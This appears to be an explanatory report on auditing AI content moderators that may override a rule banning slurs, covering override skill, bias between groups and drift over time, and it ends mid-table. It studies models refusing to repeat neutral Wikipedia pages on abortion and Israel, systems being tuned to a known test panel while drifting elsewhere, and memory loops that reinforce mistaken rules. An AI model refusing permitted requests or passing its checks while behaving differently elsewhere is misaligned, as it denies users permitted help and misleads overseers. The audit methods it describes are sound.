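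Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to rate most judges individually. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm more reliably than they could identify those judges. Closer public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed the algorithm's advice to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

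### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, comparable to data entry or call centre jobs. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while one with a better rating went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made.

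The main outcome was how long workers stayed, because turnover was expensive. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter. But managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers whose stays were 6 to 7 percent shorter, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

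This doesn't prove that the exceptions were bad, because managers who make many exceptions may differ in other ways. The firms' records also didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because every green applicant turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4 percent longer than the yellows, a difference too uncertain to be strong evidence. The managers might also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, and Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions improved it.

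A ban on listed slurs should be much easier to improve on than the bail algorithm or the hiring test, so the two studies don't show that most overrides in moderation do harm. The algorithm and the test combined many facts, and their developers had fitted them to the outcome that the researchers measured. The ban depends only on whether a word is present, and nobody has fitted it to any outcome. The studies are still relevant to moderation because they suggest that some people are much better than others at deciding when to overrule a recommendation. How often they do so is an uncertain guide to their skill. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, but the better bail judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the rest.

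### Why moderation rarely has an outcome to check

Angelova and colleagues could grade judges because the law gave them a single aim that can be measured from court records. They point out that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where a judge may legitimately pursue several aims at once. Moderation is more like sentencing, because a platform wants people to be able to report abuse and also wants members of the group a slur refers to to feel welcome. If an override helps with one aim and hurts the other, nobody can tell from a record of events whether it was right until somebody decides how much each aim matters.

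The relevant events are also hard to observe. A court records whether a defendant appears, but a platform has no record of why someone who read a slur gradually stopped using the site. Platforms do record reports, replies and blocks, but these partly reflect how many people saw a post and how organised its opponents are. A post with 50 reports may be an attack, or it may have embarrassed a large group of fans by accurately describing abuse.

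When a post is removed, auditors can't observe whether it would have started a fight or comforted someone. Studies of bail decisions have the same problem with detained defendants, and comparing strict judges with lenient ones helped to address it. A platform that uses one model for every post can't make a similar comparison between moderators.

The platform could create the comparison by experiment, letting a random half of the moderator's overrides stand for two months and removing the posts in the other half. It would need an outcome it can measure whether or not a post stays up, such as whether the author is still active a month later. If 85 percent of authors stay active when their posts stay up and 80 percent do when their posts are removed, the auditor needs about 920 posts in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 overrides a month, two months would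 give 1,000 posts in each half, which is just enough.

But the experiment would require removing about 1,000 posts that the moderator thought deserved an exception, many of them by people reporting abuse. It would also measure only the effect on authors. Hundreds or thousands of people may have read each post, and the effects on them could together matter more than the effect on the author, even if the effect on each reader is far too small to detect.

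Some rules have outcomes a platform could check. When Meta allowed appeals for medicines in Sri Lanka, it could have asked hospitals whether usable drugs arrived, and looked for sellers of fake or expired ones. If a moderator makes an exception for a post that looks like a scam, victims may later complain of losing money. For most posts that contain a slur, the auditor will have to rely on human judgment and on whether the written policy supports the decision.

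## Bias in who benefits from overrides

An AI moderator's overrides can each be sensible even if it makes them more readily for some groups of people than for others. An auditor who checks the overrides one at a time won't notice this bias, because the evidence is in similar posts that the moderator removed. To find it, the auditor has to compare how the moderator treated similar posts from different groups, including the posts it removed.

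Bias here means any disparity between groups that remains when comparing posts that are alike in every respect that should matter. It can come from the rule itself, for instance if the list of slurs covers words that one group uses about itself but not similar words that another group uses. It can also arise when the moderator misreads one group's posts more often, or when it makes exceptions. A platform needs to know the source of the bias, because rewriting the list won't help if the moderator misreads the posts.

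### Three questions about two groups

People who ask whether a moderator's overrides are biased may have any of three questions in mind.

| Question | Measure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Do the groups have different override rates? | A's override rate − B's override rate | The log is complete, and the auditor knows which group each author belongs to |
| Do the rates differ among comparable posts? | The same subtraction, for one kind of post at a time | The kinds capture everything that should matter, and the auditor sorted both groups' posts equally well |
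| Would the decision change if only the author's apparent identity changed? | (Posts left up only under an A identity − posts left up only under a B identity) / posts replayed | The new identity doesn't change what the post means |

Override rates are hard to compare between groups because platforms rarely know their users' race, religion or sexuality. An auditor may have to ask a sample of users or guess from their profiles. Wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. If the true override rates are 6 and 4 percent in two groups of equal size, and the auditor puts a fifth of each group's posts in the wrong group, the rates will appear to be 5.6 and 4.4 percent.

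### More overrides, worse treatment

Suppose members of group A wrote half of the hypothetical platform's 20,000 rule matches and members of group B wrote the other half. Each group has a slur that some of its members have reclaimed, meaning they use it among themselves with pride or affection.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed uses | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Reclaimed uses left up | 550 (11%) | 320 (16%) |
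| Other matches | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Other matches left up | 50 (1%) | 80 (1%) |
| All overrides | 600 (6%) | 400 (4%) |

The first two measures point in opposite directions:

gap in override rates = 6% − 4% = +2 points

gap among reclaimed uses = 11% − 16% = −5 points

gap among other matches = 1% − 1% = 0 points

Group A gets more overrides because its members post far more reclaimed uses, which the moderator leaves up more often than other matches. But it leaves up a smaller share of A's reclaimed uses than of B's. At B's rate, it would have left up 800 of A's reclaimed uses instead of 550. This is close to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses once the cases are split by type.

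The second comparison is the better guide to bias because it compares posts of the same kind, but it isn't conclusive. The platform's discretion clause allows an override only if removal would plainly defeat the rule's purpose, and an outsider can't always tell that a slur is being reclaimed. If A's members tend to use their slur in short replies and B's in long posts about pride, the moderator may have good reason to spare fewer of A's posts. The auditor would then need a narrower category than "reclaimed", such as short replies, within which to compare the two groups.

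### Who decided what counts as reclaimed

Somebody also had to sort the 7,000 reclaimed uses from the rest, and mistakes at that stage can create a gap or hide one. Suppose the people who did the sorting knew little about group B and recognised only its most obvious reclaimed uses. They put another 1,000 of them among the "other matches", where the moderator spared 1 percent, or 10 posts. B's true rate would then be

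(320 + 10) / (2,000 + 1,000) = 11 percent

This equals A's rate, so the sorting would account for the whole five-point gap. If they had instead missed 1,000 of A's reclaimed uses, A's true rate would be (550 + 10) / 6,000, or 9.3 percent, and the gap would be larger than it looked.

An audit is most likely to miss bias when the same model both moderates the posts and sorts them for the audit. A model that can't recognise group A's reclaimed uses of slurs will remove those posts and then classify them as ordinary abuse, so they won't count against it. Members of each group should do the sorting instead, with several people classifying each post without seeing the moderator's decision. Because they will sometimes disagree, the auditor can check whether the gap between groups remains when the comparison includes only posts on which nearly all of them agreed.

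### Changing only the author

An auditor can avoid sorting posts by replaying the same post under two identities. The auditor might give the moderator the post about the woman on the bus once with a profile that suggests its author belongs to group A, and once with a profile that suggests group B. The author's group should not affect whether the post reports abuse.

Suppose the auditor does this with 1,000 posts that report abuse. The moderator leaves up 10 of them only under an A identity and 30 only under a B identity:

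identity effect = (10 − 30) / 1,000 = −2 points

Some of these 40 changes are probably noise, but noise shouldn't favour either identity. If noise were the only cause, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in only about one in 450 such tests.

The same test gives the wrong result for reclaimed slurs. A sentence can be affectionate from a member of the group and an attack from an outsider, so changing the author can change the meaning. A moderator that always ignored the author would pass the test but couldn't recognise reclamation. For these posts, the auditor has to return to the second question and compare how the moderator treats members of A who use A's slur with how it treats members of B who use B's.

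### Departures and race in the federal courts

US federal sentencing provides the best-known evidence that allowing departures from a rule can widen a racial gap. In *Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in Sentencing*, Mustard (2001) studied 77,236 people sentenced between October 1991 and September 1994, when the federal sentencing guidelines were still binding on judges. He compared people in the same cell of the guidelines' table and adjusted for offence type and court district.

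| Comparison | Black–white gap in average sentence |
|---|---|
| All cases, no adjustment | 32.0 months |
| All cases, adjusted | 5.5 months |
| Only cases without a departure, adjusted | 2.4 months |

Judges departed from the guidelines in 27 percent of cases, nearly always to give a shorter sentence. Leaving those cases out reduced the adjusted gap from 5.5 months to 2.4, so Mustard attributed about 56 percent of the gap to departures. For drug trafficking, the largest category, the gap was 10.5 months, and departures accounted for roughly two-thirds of it.

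Departures widened the gap in two ways. Black defendants had about 37 percent lower odds of a downward departure than white defendants with similar offences and records. When they got one, it took 5.7 fewer months off the sentence than for white defendants. Adjusting for education, income, age and other personal facts reduced these differences but didn't remove them. A platform's override is usually all or nothing. But if its moderator can restrict a post instead of removing it, an auditor should check both how often each group gets leniency and how much it gets.

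Judges may have discriminated, or they may have noticed facts that Mustard's data left out and that happened to favour white defendants more often. The data had no information about victims and didn't identify the judge. Mustard considered the two explanations hard to tell apart because they predict much the same pattern. Some departures were also rewards for helping prosecutors. Police and prosecutors may have approached white defendants for help more often, and Black defendants may have had less reason to trust them. If so, part of the gap arose before the judge had a choice to make.

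The 56 percent figure has another weakness. It relies on excluding the cases with departures, but finding the gap that the guidelines alone would have produced requires keeping those cases and giving those defendants a sentence inside the guideline range. Their sentences might have made the gap larger or smaller than 2.4 months.

Researchers still disagree about whether racial gaps grew after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. Bail researchers have made more progress in dealing with omitted facts. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied New York City, where judges release white defendants before trial more often than Black defendants. They used the nearly random assignment of judges to estimate the average pretrial misconduct to expect in each racial group, including from people whom judges had detained. This let them separate differences in risk from differences in treatment, and they attributed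 two-thirds of the gap to treatment. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk. A moderator would do something similar if it took an author's dialect as a clue that a slur was hostile.

Like the comparison of bail judges with an algorithm, this method needs a measurable outcome, so it would work for few of a platform's rules.

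### Judging the close calls

An outcome test checks for bias by comparing how decisions turn out for different groups. A judge who applies one standard to everybody will release people up to a certain level of risk and detain the rest. The people just inside that limit, the marginal releases, should be about equally risky whether they are white or Black. If marginal white defendants commit more crimes after release than marginal Black defendants, the judge was accepting more risk from white defendants.

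David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang applied this test to Miami and Philadelphia in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*. They identified marginal releases by comparing judges, since the extra people released by a slightly more lenient judge are those a stricter one would have detained. In a draft of the study, marginal white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants. Rearrest also reflects police behaviour, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference in conduct was larger.

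The test has to use marginal cases because averages can be misleading. Reviewers at the hypothetical platform agreed with 620 of the moderator's 1,000 overrides. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 were clear cases and 700 were close calls, and the reviewers agreed with 90 percent of the clear cases and half of the close calls.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 250, of which 225 right | 50, of which 45 right |
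| Close calls | 350, of which 175 right | 350, of which 175 right |
| All overrides | 600, of which 400 right (67%) | 400, of which 220 right (55%) |

The moderator was right in about half of the close calls in both groups, which is what a single standard would produce. A's average is higher only because A had more clear cases, so it does not show that the moderator required stronger grounds to spare a post from A. A's lower rate for reclaimed uses would then need another explanation, such as slang that the moderator did not understand.

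If the moderator is a language model, the auditor can use replays to find close calls. Reviewers can then judge those posts, though they may be biased too. Hiding the author's group from reviewers would help with posts that report abuse, but not with reclaimed slurs, where the group is part of the evidence.

### Reclaimed slurs in 2026

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether AI systems can recognise reclaimed slurs. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and in about 59 percent of posts the majority considered the use reclaimed.

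The researchers compared four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) with four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Neither type did consistently better, although the researchers had expected the general-purpose models to do so. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it came from, while LlamaGuard and Llama were almost tied. WildGuard, designed for checking conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

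No system agreed well with the communities. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest for the slur aimed at women and lowest for the one aimed at Black people, for which nearly every system scored below zero. That slur had only 100 posts, so scores slightly below zero can't be distinguished from zero.

One reason may be that the annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a post and a slur. A model that assumed an outsider had written the post could reasonably call it derogatory.

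Chance and Chang also tried a longer "steered" prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, but Llama and WildChat got worse. The prompt also told the models to assume that the post's author belonged to the community. The researchers treat this as a test of definitions, but the experiment can't separate how much of any improvement came from the definitions and how much from the added information about the author. The models' written reasons changed more clearly than their decisions. The models repeated the prompt's vocabulary whether they labelled a post reclaimed or derogatory.

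ShieldGemma was given something closer to a written exception, a sentence added to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the sentence made the model more lenient without helping it tell the two apart. That seems too harsh, since the estimate fell about twice as far for reclaimed uses. But they are right to warn that the sentence would also let through more real abuse.

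Most of this is evidence of bias in applying a rule. LlamaGuard's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. An affectionate use of a slur doesn't do that, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses at high rates. ShieldGemma's original policy mentions racial slurs by name, so the rule itself may be part of the cause. The study didn't test overrides, because no system had permission to depart from its policy. A moderator with a discretion clause would still have to recognise a reclaimed use before it could allow it, and if it recognises fewer of A's than of B's, its overrides will favour B.

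The general-purpose models in this audit date from 2024 or earlier, and several successors to them have been released since, so the results don't show how well a model released in late 2026 would do. A platform can repeat the test cheaply with its own moderator, and it should give the moderator the information it has about the author.

### Twitch and the commercial filters of 2024

Two older audits tested systems that ordinary users encountered. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) examined AutoMod, which Twitch streamers can switch on to filter their live chat. They ran their tests between December 2024 and January 2025, in private channels so that nobody else would see the messages.

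Twitch's written guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way or as a term of endearment. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless messages containing them, many of them educational or empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these messages at a middle setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest one.

AutoMod seems to have relied heavily on particular words, so it often blocked harmless uses of them and let through contempt in polite language. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that contained no slurs and had passed the filter. When they replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups, AutoMod blocked all 110. Across the whole audit, it caught only 22 percent of hateful messages.

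Twitch's written policy contained the exception, but the software failed to apply it. The failure suggests a burden on any group whose members often use such words about themselves, although the test of empowering messages didn't compare one group with another. It isn't evidence that Twitch's rule was biased. The 98.5 percent figure comes from phrases that the researchers picked because they were sensitive, so the rate in ordinary chat was probably lower.

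*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), the other audit, covered five services that offered automatic moderation to other companies: OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Perspective API, which also belongs to Google and is now being retired. The researchers sent them more than five million requests in 2024. They compared groups by two error rates, the share of harmless posts a service flagged and the share of hateful posts it missed.

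In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Services also tended to flag too many harmless statements about Black and LGBTQ people, and they often missed hatred of disabled people that contained no obvious insult.

Comparing error rates is one way to ask the second question, with posts sorted into "harmless" and "hateful". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this comparison depends on the labels being accurate and on each group's posts being similarly hard to judge. If one group's harmless posts include more edge cases, a service will make more mistakes about them even if it treats every group alike.

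They therefore also ran a swap test, replacing a word for a minority, such as "gay", with the corresponding word for the majority and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. On average, sentences containing "gay" scored 0.24 higher for hate than the swapped versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. This test doesn't answer the third question, because it changed the group a sentence was about, not the person who wrote it. A service that treats authors equally could still make it harder for anyone to talk about being gay.

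Each customer decided what to forbid and at what score to act, so the biased scores affected how platforms applied their rules, whatever those rules were. All five services may have changed in the more than two years since the tests. Using error rates and swaps together is still useful, because an unfair mix of hard cases can distort the error rates but not the swaps.

### What the rule does without overrides

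A defender of discretion can reply that strict rules burden groups unequally too. Mustard gives an example from the drug laws of the 1990s. Possessing five grams of crack cocaine carried a minimum sentence of five years, while possessing the same amount of powder cocaine was a misdemeanour punishable by less than a year. More than 90 percent of the people convicted of the crack offence were Black, while powder users were mostly white. A judge who followed these laws exactly would still have produced a racial gap in sentences. Mustard's adjusted figures leave this gap out because they compare only people whom the law treated alike.

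An auditor who finds that overrides are unequal still has to compare the results with what the rule would have produced on its own. Albright (2024) made this comparison for Kentucky bail decisions in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides*, and in early 2011 judges received the score without any advice on how to use it. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. Judges could override the recommendation and require money bail, so these overrides were harsh rather than lenient.

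| Arrangement | White defendants' lead in avoiding money bail |
|---|---|
| Judges had scores but no recommendation | 1.4 points |
| Every judge follows the recommendation (calculated) | 3.3 points |
| Judges could override the recommendation | 9.3 points |

The recommendation alone would have produced a gap of 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. The other 6 points came from judges departing from it. Among defendants with the same score, the recommendation raised white defendants' chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 points, compared with 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points is fairly uncertain and could plausibly be from 1 to 15.

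Most of the racial difference arose because judges in counties with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone, not because individual judges treated their own Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the new law, the difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Albright speculates that the recommendation gave judges in these counties less political protection if a released defendant committed a crime. The pattern across counties also became statistically uncertain once she accounted for which counties were rural.

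An auditor who checked each judge separately for prejudice could have missed most of this gap. A platform with a single AI moderator doesn't have differences between judges, but it may create similar ones if it gives the model a stricter prompt in one language than in another. Meta's cross-check program had a similar effect because it gave some users better access to reviewers who could make exceptions.

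The new arrangement was unequal, but it left both groups better off. Before June 2011, only about 31 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants avoided money bail. The gap was small because judges were strict with nearly everyone.

The hypothetical platform faces a similar choice. Without the discretion clause, its moderator would remove every reclaimed use in both groups.

| Reclaimed uses removed | Group A | Group B | Difference |
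|---|---|---|---|
| Without the clause | 5,000 (100%) | 2,000 (100%) | 3,000 posts, 0 points |
| With the clause | 4,450 (89%) | 1,680 (84%) | 2,770 posts, 5 points |

Whether the clause makes things fairer depends on the measure. It narrows the gap between the groups in the number of posts removed but widens the gap in the share removed. Neither measure adjusts for group size. If A has 200,000 members on the platform and B has 800,000, the rule already matches one post for every 20 members of A and one for every 80 members of B. That inequality comes from the list of slurs and how people use the words on it, and changing the moderator's overrides would remove little of it.

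Deleting the clause would immediately close the five-point gap, but the moderator would then take down the 870 reclaimed uses it now leaves up, 550 of them by members of A. Leaving up A's reclaimed uses as often as B's would also close the gap, and would keep 250 more of them up.

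## Change in overrides over time

The auditor measured the gap between groups A and B from one month's decisions. Suppose the auditor looks again a year later and finds that the moderator now leaves up 6 percent of rule matches instead of 5. The moderator may have changed, but the increase could also come from users posting different things or the platform rewriting its policy.

Drift occurs when a moderator's decisions on the same kind of case change over time without a deliberate change in policy. To identify it, an auditor has to rule out other reasons for a change in the override rate.

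### Five causes of a changing rate

The last column below shows what would happen if the auditor replayed a fixed case panel, which is a set of old posts kept unchanged.

| Cause | Example | Drift? | Decisions on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different posts | More people reclaim a slur | No | Stay the same |
| Changed policy | The platform extends its discretion clause to song lyrics | No | Change, ideally only for lyrics |
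| New model version | A vendor replaces the model | Yes, if decisions change | Change |
| Changed prompt or ruleset | An engineer shortens the prompt to save money | Yes, if decisions change | Change, if the replay uses the new prompt |
| Earlier overrides fed back as examples | The prompt includes similar past decisions | Yes, if decisions change | Change, if the replay uses the live examples |

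Different posts can move the rate a long way. Of the hypothetical platform's 20,000 monthly matches, 7,000 are reclaimed uses, of which the moderator leaves up 12.4 percent, and 13,000 are other matches, of which it leaves up 1 percent. If reclaimed uses rise to 8,000 and other matches fall to 12,000, the same moderator will make about 1,114 overrides instead of 1,000, and its rate will be 5.6 percent. The auditor can remove this effect by applying the new month's rates to the old mix of posts:

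adjusted rate = 0.35 × 12.4% + 0.65 × 1% ≈ 5%

The moderator reviews only what the platform's earlier classifier sends it, so a change to that classifier can also change the mix. Kath and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that scores from Google's Perspective API shifted enough between evaluation periods to alter the ranking of the models it was used to compare.

A change in overrides that results from a change in policy is not a fault in the moderator. Federal judges departed from the sentencing guidelines more often after *Booker* because the law had changed. But an edit may affect decisions it was not meant to change, and the effect may be large even if the edit was meant to change nothing. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to a prompt that had contained only short definitions, models flagged roughly half as many posts. An engineer who cut those details to save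 money could reverse that effect without intending to change the policy.

### When overrides become examples

Some AI systems store their past decisions and add those from similar cases to the prompt for a new one. On a moderation platform, an override could then help justify later ones, so overrides could increase even if nobody edited the policy, the prompt's instructions or the model. Suppose there would be 1,000 overrides a month without this effect, and every 100 overrides in one month lead to 20 extra ones in the next. The monthly total would go from 1,000 to 1,200, then 1,240, then 1,248, and settle at 1,000 / (1 − 0.2) = 1,250. If every 100 led to 100 or more extra ones, the total would keep rising until something else stopped it.

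*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of memory on three tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. It compared a fixed set of correct examples with three ways of adding the system's own work: all of it, only what a language model approved, or only what matched the known right answer.

| Task | Fixed examples | Add everything | Add what a model approves | Add only correct work |
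|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Identifying network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Adding everything did worse than adding nothing, though only slightly for network attacks. Adding only correct work did best each time. When a new task closely resembled an old one, the system tended to copy the stored answer, whether or not it was right. A platform has no answer key for overrides, so it can't easily reproduce the last column, but it could store only overrides that reviewers have approved.

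The choice of examples matters as well as their quality. Majumdar and colleagues found that showing models the most similar past moderation decisions made them flag too many posts, especially for rudeness. Their prompts contained ten examples of each kind of violation but only ten safe posts in total. A moderator shown many similar overrides and few removals might instead flag too few posts.

Deleting a bad example may not be enough, because some systems also summarise past work into rules for themselves. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a mistaken rule can shape later decisions, and how the system can then derive the same rule from those decisions even after somebody has deleted it. A moderator that had once inferred "quotation marks make any slur acceptable" could relearn it from the posts it left up under that rule. Wang and colleagues found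 associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it. Their remedy was to keep the records, write fresh guidance for each task and discard that guidance afterwards. This usually worked better than storing rules, though one of the three models they tested did slightly better on one benchmark when it kept both records and rules.

### What a fixed case panel can show

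A panel works best as a before-and-after test. The hypothetical platform could replay 1,000 old rule matches the day before it changes models and again the day after. About 40 decisions would differ even if nothing had changed, since 4 percent did in the earlier replay of a whole month. But noise should change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other. If 50 decisions change and 42 go from "leave up" to "remove", the new model is stricter.

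Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test by three people from Kleros, a company that has crowds of human jurors resolve disputes online. They gave 99 real disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers to Claude Opus 4.7 and then to its successor, Opus 4.8, with identical instructions. The two models agreed on 88. Of the other 11, ten changed from a win for the customer to a win for the company and one changed the other way, so customers' wins fell from 14 to 5.

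If both directions had been equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 85 tests, so the newer version was probably harder on customers. Its written reasons required more proof from them. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. Opus 4.7 found strong signs of fraud. Opus 4.8 called the company's defence weak but concluded that the customer hadn't proved the claim. Kleros has an interest in showing that AI judges are unreliable, but anyone can repeat the test.

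Not every new version makes such a difference. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four sets of judging tasks and found no reliable change in accuracy between releases. Two releases can still be equally accurate and decide individual cases differently, as can repeated runs of one model. Yang and colleagues also warn that accuracy alone can't show why a measurement changed.

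The platform can identify the cause of a change in overrides by changing one thing at a time. If it introduced a new model and a new prompt on the same day, it should also replay the panel with the new model and old prompt, and with the old model and new prompt. To do this, it must have kept the old model and prompt.

A panel can't reflect later changes in what users post. If the live override rate rises while the panel's stays flat, such a change is the likely cause, but the moderator may also have begun to mishandle a kind of post that the panel doesn't contain. The panel should also include posts that match no rule, or it will miss overrides in which the moderator removes a post.

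The platform has to renew part of its panel of cases because slang and news events change. A panel from 2024 would do little to test how the moderator handles a slur coined in 2026. But replacing every case at once would make the old and new results impossible to compare. The platform could keep 700 of its 1,000 cases for years and replace 100 of the other 300 every quarter. At each replacement, it would run the outgoing and incoming cases side by side once.

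Part of the panel also has to be secret. Engineers who can see the cases may adjust the prompt until the moderator gets them right, and published cases may end up in a model's training data. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) similarly argue in *Silent Updates* that an AI company could do well on a known set of test questions while its model drifts on everything else. They suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders hold private ones, but acknowledge that neither removes the problem. Publishing some cases is still useful because it lets outsiders see what kind of decision the panel tests. If results improve on the published cases but not on the secret ones, somebody has probably tuned the moderator to the test.

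### Asking models to repeat Wikipedia

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek between July and September 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as gun policy and censorship in China, and kept the text of each page unchanged. Every two weeks they sent each model the words "repeat after me:" followed by a page, and counted how often the model refused. They sent DeepSeek the pages in English and in Chinese translation. Once a week, they also sent the pages without the "repeat after me:" prompt to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful text.

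Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, but the rates for some topics changed abruptly. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent shortly afterwards.

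These percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, so the jump on Israel was at most four pages, each sent once per round. The jump in GPT-5's refusals on abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

To check whether the change on abortion was noise, Dai and colleagues sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page before. If the chance of refusal had been 75 percent all along, the page would have avoided refusal in even three rounds in a row only about one time in 64. These reruns are good evidence that the model's behaviour had changed.

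The results don't show why the overrides changed. A Texas bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills passed on 3 September, and ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news in late August. OpenAI had announced no policy change on either subject. Dai and colleagues say the changes may have been a response to political pressure, but they can't establish this, and other system updates or randomness could also explain the patterns. Of the five causes in the table, they could exclude different posts, because the pages were frozen, and any change to their own prompt. They couldn't distinguish a deliberate policy change from a new model version or an edit to OpenAI's hidden instructions.

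The researchers' method also changed during the study. In the first round, GPT-4.1 gave 103 of its 166 refusals because a page was too long. From 15 August, the researchers shortened such pages and tried again, so rates before and after that date aren't fully comparable. Both jumps came after the change. The researchers also identified refusals mainly by a list of phrases, and didn't count cases where a model gave a summary instead of the text without saying so. GPT-5's rate may therefore be low partly because it declines in a different way.

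None of the models in the study had a written rule to override, so the study is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about overrides. It also shows that running everything weekly for a year would cost about $11,000 to $14,000, and sending each page 100 times could multiply that by 100. A platform can keep costs down by replaying most of its panel once and repeating only the cases that change.

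### Names that stay the same while models change

People have worried about unannounced changes to AI models since the early chatbots. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023.

Later researchers have automated the search. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes checking 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to customers, every hour for more than four months. The researchers requested the probabilities a model gave to a single next token, which is much cheaper than having it write an answer. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. Two of the companies serving these models said they couldn't share details, and one added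 that it makes changes regularly.

A platform can't learn from a test like this whether any moderation decision changed, or what caused the shift. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, model compression and edits to hidden instructions among the possible causes. The hourly test gives the platform a cheap way to decide when to replay the panel.

Some companies say openly that a model name will point to different models over time. The name "deepseek-chat", which Dai and colleagues used in their study, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A platform can avoid these changes by asking for a dated version, which five of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined describe in their documentation. Even then, the company may change the filters or instructions around the model.

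### Two alarms for a slow rise

Abrupt changes are fairly easy to notice. A slow one can stay within the normal variation from month to month for a long time. With 20,000 matches and a true override rate of 5 percent, the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

standard error = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20,000) = 0.00154, or 0.154 percentage points

Suppose the true override rate rises from 5 percent by 0.05 percentage points a month. A simple alarm sounds when one month's rate is more than three standard errors, or 0.46 points, away from 5 percent. The rise reaches 0.45 points in month 9 and 0.50 in month 10, so the alarm should sound in month 10.

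A cumulative-sum chart is faster because it adds up small deviations instead of judging each month alone. If *z* is the month's deviation from 5 percent, measured in standard errors, then

new sum = old sum + *z* − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

The 0.5 is an allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing is wrong. The alarm sounds when the sum passes 4. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives both as common settings.

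| Month | Override rate | *z* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
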